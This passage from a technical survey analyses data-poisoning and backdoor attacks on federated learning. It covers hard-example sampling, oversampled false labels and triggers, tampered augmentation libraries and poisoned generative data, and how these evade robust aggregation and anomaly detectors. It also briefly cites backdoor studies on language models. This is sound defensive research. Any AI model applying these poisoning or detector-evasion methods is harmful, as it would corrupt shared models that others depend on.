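The experiments used 100 clients. Ten took part in each of 250 rounds and made five local passes over their data. In the main test, 10% of the clients were malicious. If the server picked clients at random, a round included one malicious client on average, and about a third of rounds included none. The clients' data were evenly mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent with plain averaging, for a simple linear classifier on pictures of clothing and for two networks on CIFAR-10. The last column is the difference between training and test accuracy.

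| Task | Attack | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, linear | None | 86.03 | 85.08 | 0.95 |
| | Hard pool | 76.07 | 75.87 | 0.20 |
| | Learned sampler | 80.78 | 72.12 | 8.66 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | None | 63.73 | 59.10 | 4.63 |
| | Hard pool | 43.60 | 40.92 | 2.68 |
| | Learned sampler | 49.17 | 39.80 | 9.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | 92.34 | 67.11 | 25.23 |
| | Hard pool | 72.73 | 56.38 | 16.35 |
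| | Learned sampler | 87.92 | 56.74 | 31.18 |

The small CNN (a convolutional network, the usual type for images) lost 18.18 points with the hard pool and 19.30 with the learned sampler. With 5% of clients malicious, the losses were 7.3 and 8.6 points, respectively. Using either of two other networks as the surrogate instead of LeNet-5 made only a moderate difference, with losses between 14.9 and 18.6 points.

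Liu and colleagues also tested a data ordering attack in the same federation. It did much less harm than choosing which examples to use, with drops of 3.69 points on the small CNN, 1.69 on ResNet-18 and 3.32 on the linear classifier. This fits the expansion, because clients here take few, small steps. A client with 480 images takes 15 steps per pass with a step size of 0.001, so $N\eta$ is only 0.015.

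The comparison with other attacks is less informative. The small CNN lost only 6.99 points under a model-poisoning attack designed to defeat robust aggregation. Because data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, the small loss is more likely to mean that this attack was poorly suited to the federation than that model poisoning is weaker.

### Whether forgetting explains the loss

Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned as it learns something new. In their account, hard examples keep the training error low while the error on unseen data slowly rises. The client would then appear to train well, so the server would have no reason to reject it.

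The results for the hard pool contradict this explanation. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed on all three tasks, but overfitting should widen it. On the small CNN, training accuracy fell by 20 points, more than test accuracy did. The learned sampler fits the explanation better, since it widened the gap each time. On ResNet-18, it lowered training accuracy by less than five points and test accuracy by more than ten. On the small CNN, however, it still lowered training accuracy by almost 15 points.

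The damage measure can't show forgetting either, because it compares the highest accuracy that the global model reaches with and without the attack. A model that reached 59% and then forgot half of what it knew would count as undamaged. A loss of 18 points therefore means that the attacked model never reached the normal model's highest accuracy.

The theory gives only an upper bound on how much the attack can change the gradient, so it doesn't show that the attack does any harm. The bound even shrinks as the gradients of the malicious batches grow. The proof also assumes that clients sample without bias, but the attack works by biasing the sampling.

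A simpler explanation is that the malicious clients train on too few images. The appendix gives an average of 860 CIFAR-10 images per client, but also a total of 48,000 for 100 clients, which is 480 each. If 480 is right, a pool of 64 images is 13% of an average client's data. Shi and colleagues' attackers did considerable damage using only small random datasets, though those attackers were a much larger share of the clients. Liu and colleagues don't report testing an equally small pool of random images, so their results can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of repetition.

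The experiments varied the batch size and the pool size, which gives some indirect evidence. The table shows the hard pool's effect on the small CNN.

| Batch size | Images in the pool | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 9.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 17.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 18.18 |
| 32 | 128 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 256 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 128 | 9.4 |

With batches of 32, larger pools did less harm, as one would expect if repetition were part of the cause. But a pool of 32 images lowered accuracy by 9.8 points with one batch size and 17.5 with another, so the number of distinct images can't fully explain the harm. Even a pool of 256 images, over half of a client's data, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. The headline result is the highest value in the table, and other settings roughly halve it. Liu and colleagues give no attack-free accuracy for the other batch sizes, so part of the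 variation may be unrelated to the attack.

Selecting by loss can also mislead a model in a way that selecting at random within a class can't. Suppose a certain kind of image belongs to class 0 in 60% of cases and to class 1 in 40%. An ideal classifier predicts class 0, so the images labelled 1 are its errors. Suppose also that the classifier is wrong on a tenth of all images, and that a client with 10% of the weight trains only on those errors, using each ten times as often as before. For every 100 images of this kind, the federation's training data then have a weight of $0.9\times60=54$ on class 0 and $0.9\times40+0.1\times10\times40=76$ on class 1. The classifier therefore switches to class 1, the less likely class, even though every label is true.

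The same calculation shows that the classifier switches its prediction whenever the likelier class has a probability below about 68%. In the basic resampling attack on two classes, the threshold was about 55% and applied only to images that might belong to one particular class. Training on errors affects close calls between any two classes.

This mechanism probably explains only part of BadSampler's effect. The small CNN was wrong on 36% of its training images, while the pool held the hardest 13%, which the surrogate got confidently rather than narrowly wrong. Client drift may have added to the damage, because five local passes over 64 unusual images can move a client's model far from the others. A test that varied only difficulty, keeping the number of images, the number of steps and the length of the update constant, would show how much each factor contributes.

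### Results under defences

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the small CNN with three robust aggregation rules and three methods for detecting anomalous clients. The table shows the global model's test accuracy in percent. The paper reports an accuracy of 59.10% without an attack in every case.

| Defence | Hard pool | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40.92 | 39.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.24 | 49.04 |
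| Krum | 50.12 | 50.09 |
| FLTrust | 51.21 | 50.12 |
| PCA-based detection | 49.29 | 46.25 |
| FoolsGold | 50.25 | 48.02 |
| FLDetector | 52.22 | 50.65 |

Most of the defences removed about half of the damage, so they were more useful than the paper's emphasis on evading them suggests. The remaining loss was still seven to thirteen points, compared with at most 1.56 points for label flipping under the same six defences.

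The identical baseline is suspicious. Training accuracy without an attack is also the same under every defence, 63.73%, so it looks as though one run with plain averaging was used for all of them. Krum, for example, keeps only one client's update per round, which normally reduces accuracy, and Liu and colleagues mention that the anomaly detectors reduce it too. If the baseline did come from plain averaging, part of the loss in the table comes from the defence. Other rows in their results suggest that this part is small, since accuracy under Krum was still 58.99% when the attackers flipped labels. Such a small loss would be surprising for Krum, however, and a separate baseline for each defence would have shown how much accuracy the defence itself removes.

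The evidence that malicious clients look honest is no clearer. Liu and colleagues calculate the cosine distance between two clients' gradients, which is zero when they point the same way, one when they are perpendicular and two when they are opposed. The average distance was 1.09 between honest clients and 0.73 between honest clients and those using the hard pool. Liu and colleagues treat a larger distance as greater similarity, but by their own formula it means less, so the malicious gradients were closer to the honest ones than the honest ones were to each other. That would help the attackers pass tests of gradient direction, but it is an odd result for clients that train on such unusual data.

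Several other numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives the hard pool's accuracy loss under the trimmed mean as 7.86 points, but the accuracies in the same row differ by 6.86. The tests on heterogeneous data are even less reliable, because the paper describes two different ways of splitting the data. In the main text, the clients' class mixes come from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5, a standard way to produce moderately uneven mixes, but the appendix describes a much more extreme split in which no client holds more than two classes.

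On this heterogeneous data, the small CNN reached 47.45% without an attack, 31.20% with the hard pool and 35.47% with the learned sampler. A second table lists 32.14% for the hard pool at the same parameter value, and its row for a value of one repeats a row from the ResNet-18 test. The attack probably works on heterogeneous data too, but these figures can't show whether it gets stronger or weaker as clients differ more.

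There seem to be no independent replications of BadSampler so far. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes it in a review of earlier attacks, but its experiments use label flipping and three model-poisoning attacks. The claim that one client in ten can lower a federated model's accuracy by 18 points with genuine, correctly labelled data therefore rests on a single paper with visible errors in its tables. A smaller effect is more credible, because Shumailov and colleagues found that the choice of batches matters a great deal in centralised training.

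### Whether a shift in difficulty shows in the class mix

Selecting hard examples usually changes the class mix, because some classes are harder than others. On CIFAR-10, models confuse cats with dogs more often than ships with trucks, so a pool of the 64 hardest images will probably contain too many animals. Liu and colleagues don't report the class mix of their pools, so part of the damage they measured could come from the changed mix rather than from the difficulty of the images.

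An attacker can avoid this side effect by picking the hardest examples of each class separately, as Hospital A did at the start of this section. The server then can't detect the selection from the attacker's class counts, even if it can see them, and their cosine similarity to the federation's class counts is unchanged.

A server that estimates the class mix from updates might detect that a client is training only on hard examples, but could mistake this for a change in class mix. The gradient of the output bias for class $c$ is $\bar s_c-q(c)$, so estimating the class's share $q(c)$ requires the model's mean prediction $\bar s_c$ on the client's data. Suppose a client trains on the hardest images from ten classes, in equal numbers, and the model misclassifies many of them as cats. Its mean prediction for cats might be 0.25, and the bias gradient would be $0.25-0.10=+0.15$. A server that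 assumed the normal mean prediction of 0.10 would calculate a cat share of −5% and conclude that the client had dropped all its cat images.

Chen and Vikalo's formula leads to a similar mistake because it multiplies class counts by the probability the model gives to wrong classes. An image whose true class gets a probability of 0.1 contributes as much as ten images whose true class gets 0.91, so a few hard images can look like many ordinary ones.

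Honest clients can produce the same signs as a client that deliberately trains only on hard examples to shift the model. A hospital that treats complicated cases has hard X-rays in every class without selecting them. Honest clients may also select examples to improve training. Shumailov and colleagues took their sorting methods from curriculum learning, which orders examples by difficulty for this purpose, and from research on choosing small, informative subsets of data.

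## Oversampling and augmentation combined with false labels or triggers

A client that repeats correctly labelled examples mainly affects how the model classifies ambiguous inputs. If it repeats examples with false labels, it can also change how the model classifies clear inputs. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that averaging can dilute false labels until they have little effect. Oversampling offsets some of this dilution by giving the poisoned examples more weight, without requiring the client to make new ones.

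Suppose all clients hold similar data, and a fraction $a$ of them relabel their images of a source class as a target class and give each of these images a weight of $r$. For an image that clearly belongs to the source class, an ideal classifier trained on the pooled data gives the false label a probability of

$$\frac{a\,r}{(1-a)+a\,r}$$

If a tenth of the clients are malicious, the false label has 10% of the total weight when all examples count equally and 36% when malicious examples are weighted by a factor of $r=5$. The classifier switches to the false label once $r$ exceeds nine.

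These figures hold if the malicious clients report the copies as additional data. If their client weights stay fixed, giving one class more weight leaves less for the others. With ten equal classes, $r=5$ raises the total weight of a malicious client's examples by a factor of 1.4, so each relabelled image counts $5/1.4=3.6$ times. The false label then gets a probability of 28%, and the classifier predicts it only if $r$ exceeds 81. Even if the malicious clients train only on relabelled images, the probability rises to just 53%.

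### How false labels and triggers respond to extra weight

False labels on ordinary images have to outnumber true ones, but a trigger avoids this problem because honest clients have no images that contain it. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested both attacks on a model that ten clients trained to classify simple sketches. The model was already accurate, and the clients trained only its last layer for 50 rounds. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as doughnuts.

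| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles classified as doughnuts | Share of all training images with the trigger | Triggered images classified as doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Five malicious clients achieved nothing by relabelling because they held few circles, while three clients that held most of the circles had some success. The threshold isn't sharp, since the three clients held 64.3% of the circles, well over half, and still succeeded only partly. Their success rate was still rising slowly at round 50, and most of the test circles had been in the model's original training data, which may have made its predictions for them harder to change. The trigger attack became steadily more effective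 as the amount of poisoned data increased.

Neither attack used oversampling. If the five clients had given their relabelled circles a weight of five, the false labels' share of the weight on circles would have risen from 21% to about 53%. Judging by the result for 64.3%, this would still have had little effect within 50 rounds. Extra weight on triggered images should help the attacker sooner, because there is no majority to overcome. Each setting had only one run, with a different set of malicious clients each time, so small differences mean little.

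Raising the share of poisoned data within a client soon stops helping the attacker. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies triggers in language models that clients train together to follow instructions. With 2% of an affected client's data poisoned, the trigger worked more than 70% of the time, and success levelled off near 95% once the share reached 6%. In a second test, which kept the share at 10%, success rose from below 1% to above 60% as the proportion of affected clients rose from 10% to 40%. An attacker whose clients already hold 10% poisoned data would therefore gain little from repeating those examples, but could still gain a great deal from recruiting more clients.

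A single malicious client may fail to plant a trigger even if all its data is poisoned. This happened in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021), where reweighting the client's data could not have helped. The client's gradients also stood out less when a smaller share of its data was poisoned, which suggests that giving poisoned examples extra weight makes an attacker easier to notice. Repeated examples might be harder to detect by inspecting the data itself. Koh (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, placed poisoned points close together to fool some anomaly detectors in centralised training, and oversampling with exact copies also clusters points.

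*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) likewise found that mixing triggered examples into each batch was too weak. The server had to select the attacker often, and even then the model learned the trigger very slowly. The paper's attack therefore enlarges the update so that averaging doesn't cancel it out. Its success isn't evidence that oversampling works.

Copying an example may also have a different effect from increasing its weight in the loss. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study of centralised training, found that success depended on how many poisoned samples a language model had seen, not on their share of the data. Attacks needed more poisoned samples when batches contained many of them, perhaps because the model has to take a number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If this holds for repeated copies, copies spread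 over many batches would have more effect than one example with a large weight.

*Back to the Drawing Board* combined false labels with crude augmentation. The attackers pooled the data of the compromised clients, flipped all the labels, and enlarged the dataset with noisy copies. Because every label was already false, the copies couldn't raise the share of poisoned data, but they increased the norm of the updates, probably because the clients trained for more steps. The damage grew only slightly with the size of the dataset. The paper calls the damage negligible when at most 1% of clients are compromised, even with datasets 1,000 times the average size. That is hard to reconcile with another of its results, in which 0.1% of clients used datasets about that large and cut accuracy on handwritten characters by about five points under plain averaging.

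### A formula for oversampled false labels

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, by Shah and Ghosh, applies the combination to image generators. A conditional GAN has a generator, which produces an image for a requested label, and a discriminator, which predicts whether an image is real and fits its label. The attackers want the generator to produce images of the source class $s$ when someone requests the target class $t$.

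A share $a$ of the clients relabel each source image with probability $p$ and give it a weight of $r$. If $P(s)$ and $P(t)$ are the classes' shares of the data, the attack moves a mass $\Delta$ from the source class to the target label. A fraction $b$ of the images with that label then shows the wrong class:

$$\Delta=a\,p\,r\,P(s),\qquad b=\frac{\Delta}{P(t)+\Delta}$$

When the source and target classes are equally common, with $a=0.1$ and $p=1$, $b$ is 0.09 without extra weight and 0.33 with $r=5$. It is much higher when the target class is rare, reaching 0.83 with $r=5$ if the source class has a 10% share and the target class 1%. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) describes the same effect in centralised training, where poisoned samples come to dominate a rare target class.

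In the paper's algorithm, each malicious client divides its loss by the total weight of its examples. The formula leaves out this division, so it needs the correction from the start of this section. With ten equal classes, the correction lowers $r=5$ to about 3.6 and $b$ from 0.33 to 0.27. The correction is small for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters with 62 classes. It matters more for large weights, since the uncorrected formula lets $b$ approach one as $r$ grows, but $b$ can't exceed 0.53 if a tenth of the clients are malicious and there are ten equal classes.

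### Whether the attack is hard to detect

Shah and Ghosh argue that the damage grows faster than the evidence of it. They compare distributions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over draws from $P$ and is zero when the two are identical. Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the distributions of genuine images of the two classes, and $\tilde P_t=(1-b)P_t+bP_s$ the poisoned target class. For small $b$,

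$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|\tilde P_t)\approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_t)-b\,\chi^2$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\tilde P_t)\approx \tfrac12\,b^2\,\chi^2$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how different the two classes are. The first divergence shrinks as the poisoned class comes to resemble the source class, so its fall measures the damage. The second measures how far the poisoned class has moved from the true one, which is what a server might notice. Doubling $b$ should double the damage and quadruple the deviation, so a weak attack would do noticeable damage while leaving little trace.

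The derivation assumes that the ratio $P_s/P_t$ stays within fixed bounds, but this assumption fails for classes that are easy to tell apart. If no image could belong to both classes, the deviation would be $-\log(1-b)$, which is about $b$ when $b$ is small. The deviation would therefore grow linearly from the start, and the attack would lose its supposed concealment.

Shah and Ghosh tested the formula with 50 clients and $p=1$. On FEMNIST, the attackers relabelled threes as twos. The table lists the measured divergences for plain flipping ($r=1$) and for oversampling ($r=5$). Without an attack, the distance to the source class was 220.99 and the deviation from the true class was 0.38.

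| Attackers | $b$, plain | Distance to source | Deviation | $b$, oversampled | Distance to source | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 222.87 | 39.87 | 0.33 | 201.30 | 33.40 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 223.43 | 22.97 | 0.50 | 190.04 | 38.40 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 160.43 | 26.44 | 0.67 | 182.84 | 41.36 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 163.68 | 49.89 | 0.75 | 151.32 | 40.98 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 141.67 | 82.09 | 0.83 | 108.68 | 79.82 |

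The deviation doesn't grow quadratically with $b$. If it did, it would have risen fourfold between $b=0.33$ and $b=0.67$, from 33.40 to about 134, but it reached only 41.36. About four fifths of the rise to 41.36 came with the first five attackers. Five attackers who flipped labels without extra weight caused a deviation of 39.87 but no measurable damage, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a weak attack.

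The measured values also can't be the divergences in the formula. For any two classes, the mixture limits the deviation to $-\log(1-b)$, which is 0.41 at $b=0.33$. The measured value is about 80 times that. The generator may not reproduce the mixture it trains on. The estimator may also be inaccurate, since it multiplies the logarithms of distance ratios between images by the number of image features, which can turn small differences into very large values.

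$b$ also doesn't capture the whole effect of the attack. The formula gives $b=0.5$ for both ten oversampling attackers and 50 plain attackers, but the distance to the source class was 190.04 in the first case and 141.67 in the second. Comparing equal numbers of attackers is more informative about oversampling. On FEMNIST, oversampling did more damage than plain flipping at eight of the ten attacker counts, but less at 20 and 25. This is some evidence that extra weight amplifies the effect of false labels, though the paper gives only one value per setting and the values fluctuate.

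The results on the three datasets shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Every divergence on CIFAR-10 is between 1.36 and 1.55 times the corresponding value on FEMNIST, and many of the irregular rises and falls occur at the same numbers of attackers. The paper attributes the difference in scale to how varied the images are, but this doesn't explain why the fluctuations match.

A server that holds real images of each class could detect the attack quite early by checking the classes separately. Shah and Ghosh also report the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. Averaged over all FEMNIST classes, it rose only from 28.4 without an attack to 30.1 with 50 oversampling attackers. For the target class alone, it rose from 31.7 to 47.2 with just five attackers, and to 89.4 with 50. Shah and Ghosh argue that a defender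 would have to monitor every pair of source and target classes, but this score needs only one check per class.

None of these tests gave extra weight to correctly labelled source images, so they don't show what oversampling does without false labels. They also concern generators, so they don't measure how many images a classifier would get wrong.

### Altered augmentation

Augmentation can introduce false labels or triggers during training while the stored dataset stays clean. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) consider a developer who installs an augmentation library that an attacker has altered. Their experiments used centralised training, with no other clients to dilute the poisoned data.

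They altered the augmentation step in three ways:

- A simple transformation, such as a rotation or blur, serves as the trigger. The altered step applies it to some of the images and changes their labels to the attacker's class.
- A generative model that should produce new images of a given class sometimes produces an image of another class with a trigger pattern. The label stays as it was.
- A function called AugMix normally blends several transformed versions of an image in random proportions. The altered version chooses the proportions so that a batch's gradient resembles that of a batch containing triggers.

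The table gives example results in percent. Trigger success is the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

| Altered step | Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Change in points | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° rotation | CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | +0.23 | 100.00 |
| Vertical flip | CIFAR-10 | 92.46 | −1.97 | 98.73 |
| Generated images | MNIST | 83.30 | −15.95 | 99.65 |
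| Generated images | Omniglot characters | 29.66 | −54.48 | 53.33 |
| Chosen AugMix proportions | CIFAR-10 | 79.10 | −4.73 | 95.77 |

The rotation attack barely affected clean accuracy, but it depended on false labels. If an honest client rotated the same images and kept their labels, the model would learn to recognise rotated objects. Rance and colleagues call the attack with generated images clean-label because the augmentation step never changes a label. However, that step produces zeros that carry the label one, so the labels no longer match the images. The large loss of clean accuracy would also reveal the attack to a developer who had an earlier result to compare it with.

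Of the three attacks, only the AugMix attack keeps every label true. After ten epochs of normal training, it needed only ten altered batches. It also did better than Shumailov and colleagues' attack with unmodified images, even with only a surrogate model, though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Blending creates new images, whose gradients can lie outside the convex hull that limits an attacker who only chooses among unmodified images. The AugMix attack therefore succeeds by altering the inputs, while the label counts stay the same.

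Later work moves the attack into generative models that developers use for augmentation. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) shows that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can carry triggers into synthetic data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) hides the trigger in the internal representation that such a model turns into an image. *PCDM* (2026) brings generated data into federated learning. Before training, each malicious client generates a poisoned dataset from its own data, then uses it in place of the original in every round. The results therefore can't show what adding synthetic copies to genuine data would do.

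How well altered augmentation would work in a federation depends on who runs it. If only one client uses it, ten altered batches would probably have little effect, because the server averages that client's update with honest ones. But clients in federated learning often download their training program from the server. If that program contains an altered augmentation library, honest clients would unknowingly poison their own data, and there might not be enough clean updates to dilute the attack.

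## Clients that reshape their data for their own benefit

A client may reshape its data to make the shared model work better on its own examples, without wishing to harm anyone. When honest clients have different data, the server trains a compromise between them, and each client would prefer a model that fits its own data better. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) shows how a client can get a better fit by exaggerating its update. The clients in that paper alter their gradients, but a client can produce some of the same effects by changing its data.

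### A four-client example

Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$, and four clients with equal weight have these losses:

$$F_1=x^2,\quad F_2=(x-1)^2+1,\quad F_3=3(x-2)^2+2,\quad F_4=(x-0.5)^2+3$$

The server looks for the point where the four gradients sum to zero. When every client is honest, the sum is $12x-15$, so the optimum is 5/4. If client 1 triples its gradient from $2x$ to $6x$, the sum becomes $16x-15$ and the optimum moves to 15/16.

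| Client | Its own optimum | Loss at 5/4 (honest) | Loss at 15/16 (client 1 triples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Clients 2 and 4 benefit too, since their optima also lie below 5/4. Client 3's loss increases by more than the other three clients' losses decrease combined, so the average loss rises.

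Client 1 can gain more by multiplying its gradient by more than three. If it multiplies by $c$, the optimum is $7.5/(5+c)$, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. This only works while the other clients stay honest. If clients 1 and 3 both triple their gradients, the optimum is 1.39, and client 1 is worse off than if both had been honest.

### The same exaggeration through data

Client 1 can reach 15/16 with an honest gradient if the server weights clients by dataset size. Suppose all four hold equally many examples, and client 1 stores each of its own three times. Its average gradient is still $2x$, but its weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and the others' weights fall to 1/6. The server now minimises

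$$\frac{3F_1+F_2+F_3+F_4}{6}$$

The minimum is the same as before, because dividing by six instead of four only changes the size of the steps. This is a case of inflated dataset size. If the server gives all clients equal weight, the copies have no effect.

A client with a fixed weight has to resample instead. Suppose client 1's loss is the mean squared distance between $x$ and its data points, which average zero. Spread among the points adds a constant to the loss but doesn't move its optimum. If client 1 trains only on points that average −1.875, its gradient is $2(x+1.875)$ and the federation's optimum is again 15/16. It can do this only if it has at least one point at or below −1.875, whereas it can multiply a gradient by any number.

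Hospital A from the earlier example could exaggerate its class mix in the same way. An ideal classifier for its patients would be trained on their own mix of 80% normal, 15% pneumonia and 5% tuberculosis, rather than the federation's 65%, 23% and 12%. If Hospital A keeps its 60% weight but drops all its tuberculosis images and trains on only its 480 normal images and eight of its pneumonia images, the federation's mix becomes 76% normal, 15% pneumonia and 9% tuberculosis. The model's predictions would then suit Hospital A's patients better, but the lung clinic would get a worse model. Hospital A could lose as well, since the model would have fewer tuberculosis images to learn from.

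### When every client exaggerates

Chakarov and colleagues work out how much a client should exaggerate in a simpler problem, estimating a mean. Client $i$ draws one number from a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The server averages the numbers that $N$ clients send, and each client wants the result to be close to its own mean. Let client 1 have the highest mean, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of all the means. If everyone is honest, client 1's expected squared error is

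$$(\bar\mu-\mu_1)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If the others stay honest, client 1 can lower this error by multiplying its number by some $c>1$ whenever

$$\mu_1(\mu_1-\bar\mu)>\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The best multiplier reduces the error by

$$\frac{\bigl(\mu_1(\mu_1-\bar\mu)-\sigma^2/N\bigr)^2}{\mu_1^2+\sigma^2}$$

With ten clients, $\mu_1=2$, $\bar\mu=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the best multiplier is 4.8, and the error falls from 1.10 to 0.38. Chakarov and colleagues interpret the condition to mean that the differences between clients are large relative to the noise. But $\mu_1$ also matters, because a client whose true mean is zero gains nothing by multiplying, however far it is from the average.

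The outcome is worse when everyone does this. In a second version, the clients' means vary around a common mean with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the common mean itself varies around zero with variance $\sigma_0^2$. Chakarov and colleagues derive the Nash equilibrium, in which no client can gain by changing its multiplier alone. With many clients and equally good data, each multiplies by about $1+\sigma_b^2/\sigma_0^2$, and each client's error approaches

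$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_b^4}{\sigma_0^2}$$

If everyone were honest, it would approach $\sigma_b^2$. When the two variances are equal, every client doubles its number and every client's error doubles.

The paper concludes that exaggeration makes everyone worse off only if the clients differ strongly. But its formula for the honest error divides a sum over clients by $N$, where the derivation gives $N^2$. With the corrected formula, the error rises when all clients exaggerate, however little they differ, provided there are enough clients.

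In the four-client example, if all the clients triple their gradients, the optimum returns to 5/4 but the server's steps become three times as long. Gradient descent on the average loss then converges only for step sizes below 2/9, compared with 2/3 when the clients are honest. If all four clients instead copy their data to triple their datasets, every weight returns to 1/4 and training proceeds as it would with honest clients.

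### A charge for long updates

To remove the incentive to exaggerate, Chakarov and colleagues have the server charge clients for long updates. If client $i$ sends the message $m_i$ in round $t$, it pays

$$C_t\Bigl(\|m_i\|^2-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|m_j\|^2\Bigr)$$

A client pays if the squared length of its update is above average and receives money if it is below average. The payments add up to zero, so the server makes no profit. The server needs only the length of each update and doesn't have to decide who is cheating.

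The charge works because a client can't affect the lengths of the others' updates in the same round. If it sends $a\,g$ instead of its honest gradient $g$, it pays an extra $C_t(a^2-1)\|g\|^2$. This extra charge is small for a slight exaggeration but grows with the square of $a$, while the possible benefit grows at most in proportion to $a-1$.

Chakarov and colleagues prove two guarantees for a client when all the others are honest. First, honesty gives the client nearly its best possible payoff, since it can gain at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/N$ by cheating. Second, its best strategy is nearly honest, since its best message differs from $g$ by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\varepsilon$, apart from added random noise of at most the same size. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a higher charge, because $C_t$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

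The proof makes several assumptions:

- Clients use FedSGD, and the server gives them equal weight.
- Every client's loss is smooth, so its gradient can't change abruptly, and strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola.
- A client's reward can't change faster than a fixed multiple, $L$, of the change in the model.
- A client may multiply its gradient by a number whose size is at least one and may add random noise.

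Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses. Even for losses that are, the charge in the theorem is hard to use. With step sizes $\eta_t$, a strong-convexity constant $m$ and a smoothness constant $H$, it is

$$C_t=\frac{\eta_t L}{N\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\prod_{l=t+1}^{T}2\,(1-2\eta_l m+\eta_l^2H^2)}$$

For small steps, each factor in the product is close to two, so the charge grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each remaining round. A hundred rounds before the end, it would be around $10^{15}$ times the charge in the last round. Chakarov and colleagues instead use a constant $C$ in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the charges they tested.

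The experiments had three clients, one of which multiplied its gradient by a factor of up to three. The tasks were recognising handwritten characters (FeMNIST), judging the sentiment of Twitter posts, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Each result is an average of ten runs. Without a charge, exaggerating its gradient clearly benefited the client on FeMNIST and Shakespeare but only marginally on Twitter. With a high enough charge, the client no longer benefited on any of the three. The charge also worked with FedAvg and with a server that took the median of each gradient coordinate, though exaggeration had less effect under the median.

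These results may overstate how much a client gains by steering the model. Each of the three FeMNIST clients combined the data of about 1,200 people, so the clients may have been fairly similar. If their gradients were identical, tripling one would only make the server's step two thirds longer. The model would then learn faster in the fixed number of rounds, and every client might benefit. Chakarov and colleagues plot only the exaggerating client's payoff. The other two clients' losses would show whether it gained at their expense.

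### Whether the charge covers reshaped data

A rule that handled every possible gradient would also handle reshaped data, but Chakarov and colleagues' rule covers only some gradients.

An extension of their theorem allows a client to change the direction of its gradient, as long as the component along its honest gradient doesn't shrink. If resampling changes the gradient from $g$ to $g+\Delta g$, this means that

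$$\langle \Delta g,\,g\rangle\ge 0$$

The condition holds when client 1 trains on points that average −1.875. When the model is at 15/16, the client's honest gradient is 1.875 and its resampled gradient is 5.625, the same as if it had tripled its honest gradient. The charge is therefore the same in both cases, and the server doesn't have to detect whether the client changed its data or its gradient.

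The charge doesn't account for duplicated data if the server weights clients by dataset size. A client that stores three copies of its data gets more weight but sends an update of the same length, so it pays nothing extra. The server could charge for the weighted update instead, but then honest clients with large datasets would pay more.

Clients can also benefit from sending shorter updates. A client that sends zero for one round saves $C_t\|g\|^2$, where $\|g\|$ is the root-mean-square length of its gradient. By the paper's bound, its reward falls by at most $C_t\,\varepsilon\,\|g\|$, so it gains in that round whenever $\|g\| > \varepsilon$. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that clients never shrink their gradients. A client could do so by training on its easiest examples, which produce short gradients but are still genuine and correctly labelled.

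The payment rule could also give honest clients a reason to reshape their data. When all clients are honest, the optimum is 5/4 and client 3 has the longest gradient, so it pays $17.3\,C$ per round to the other three. When client 1 triples its gradient, the optimum moves to 15/16. Client 1 then pays $17.8\,C$, but client 3, which is still honest, pays $29.8\,C$. A lung clinic whose X-rays differ from the other clients' might be in the same position as client 3. It could pay less by leaving out its most unusual cases, which may be the ones the federation needs most.

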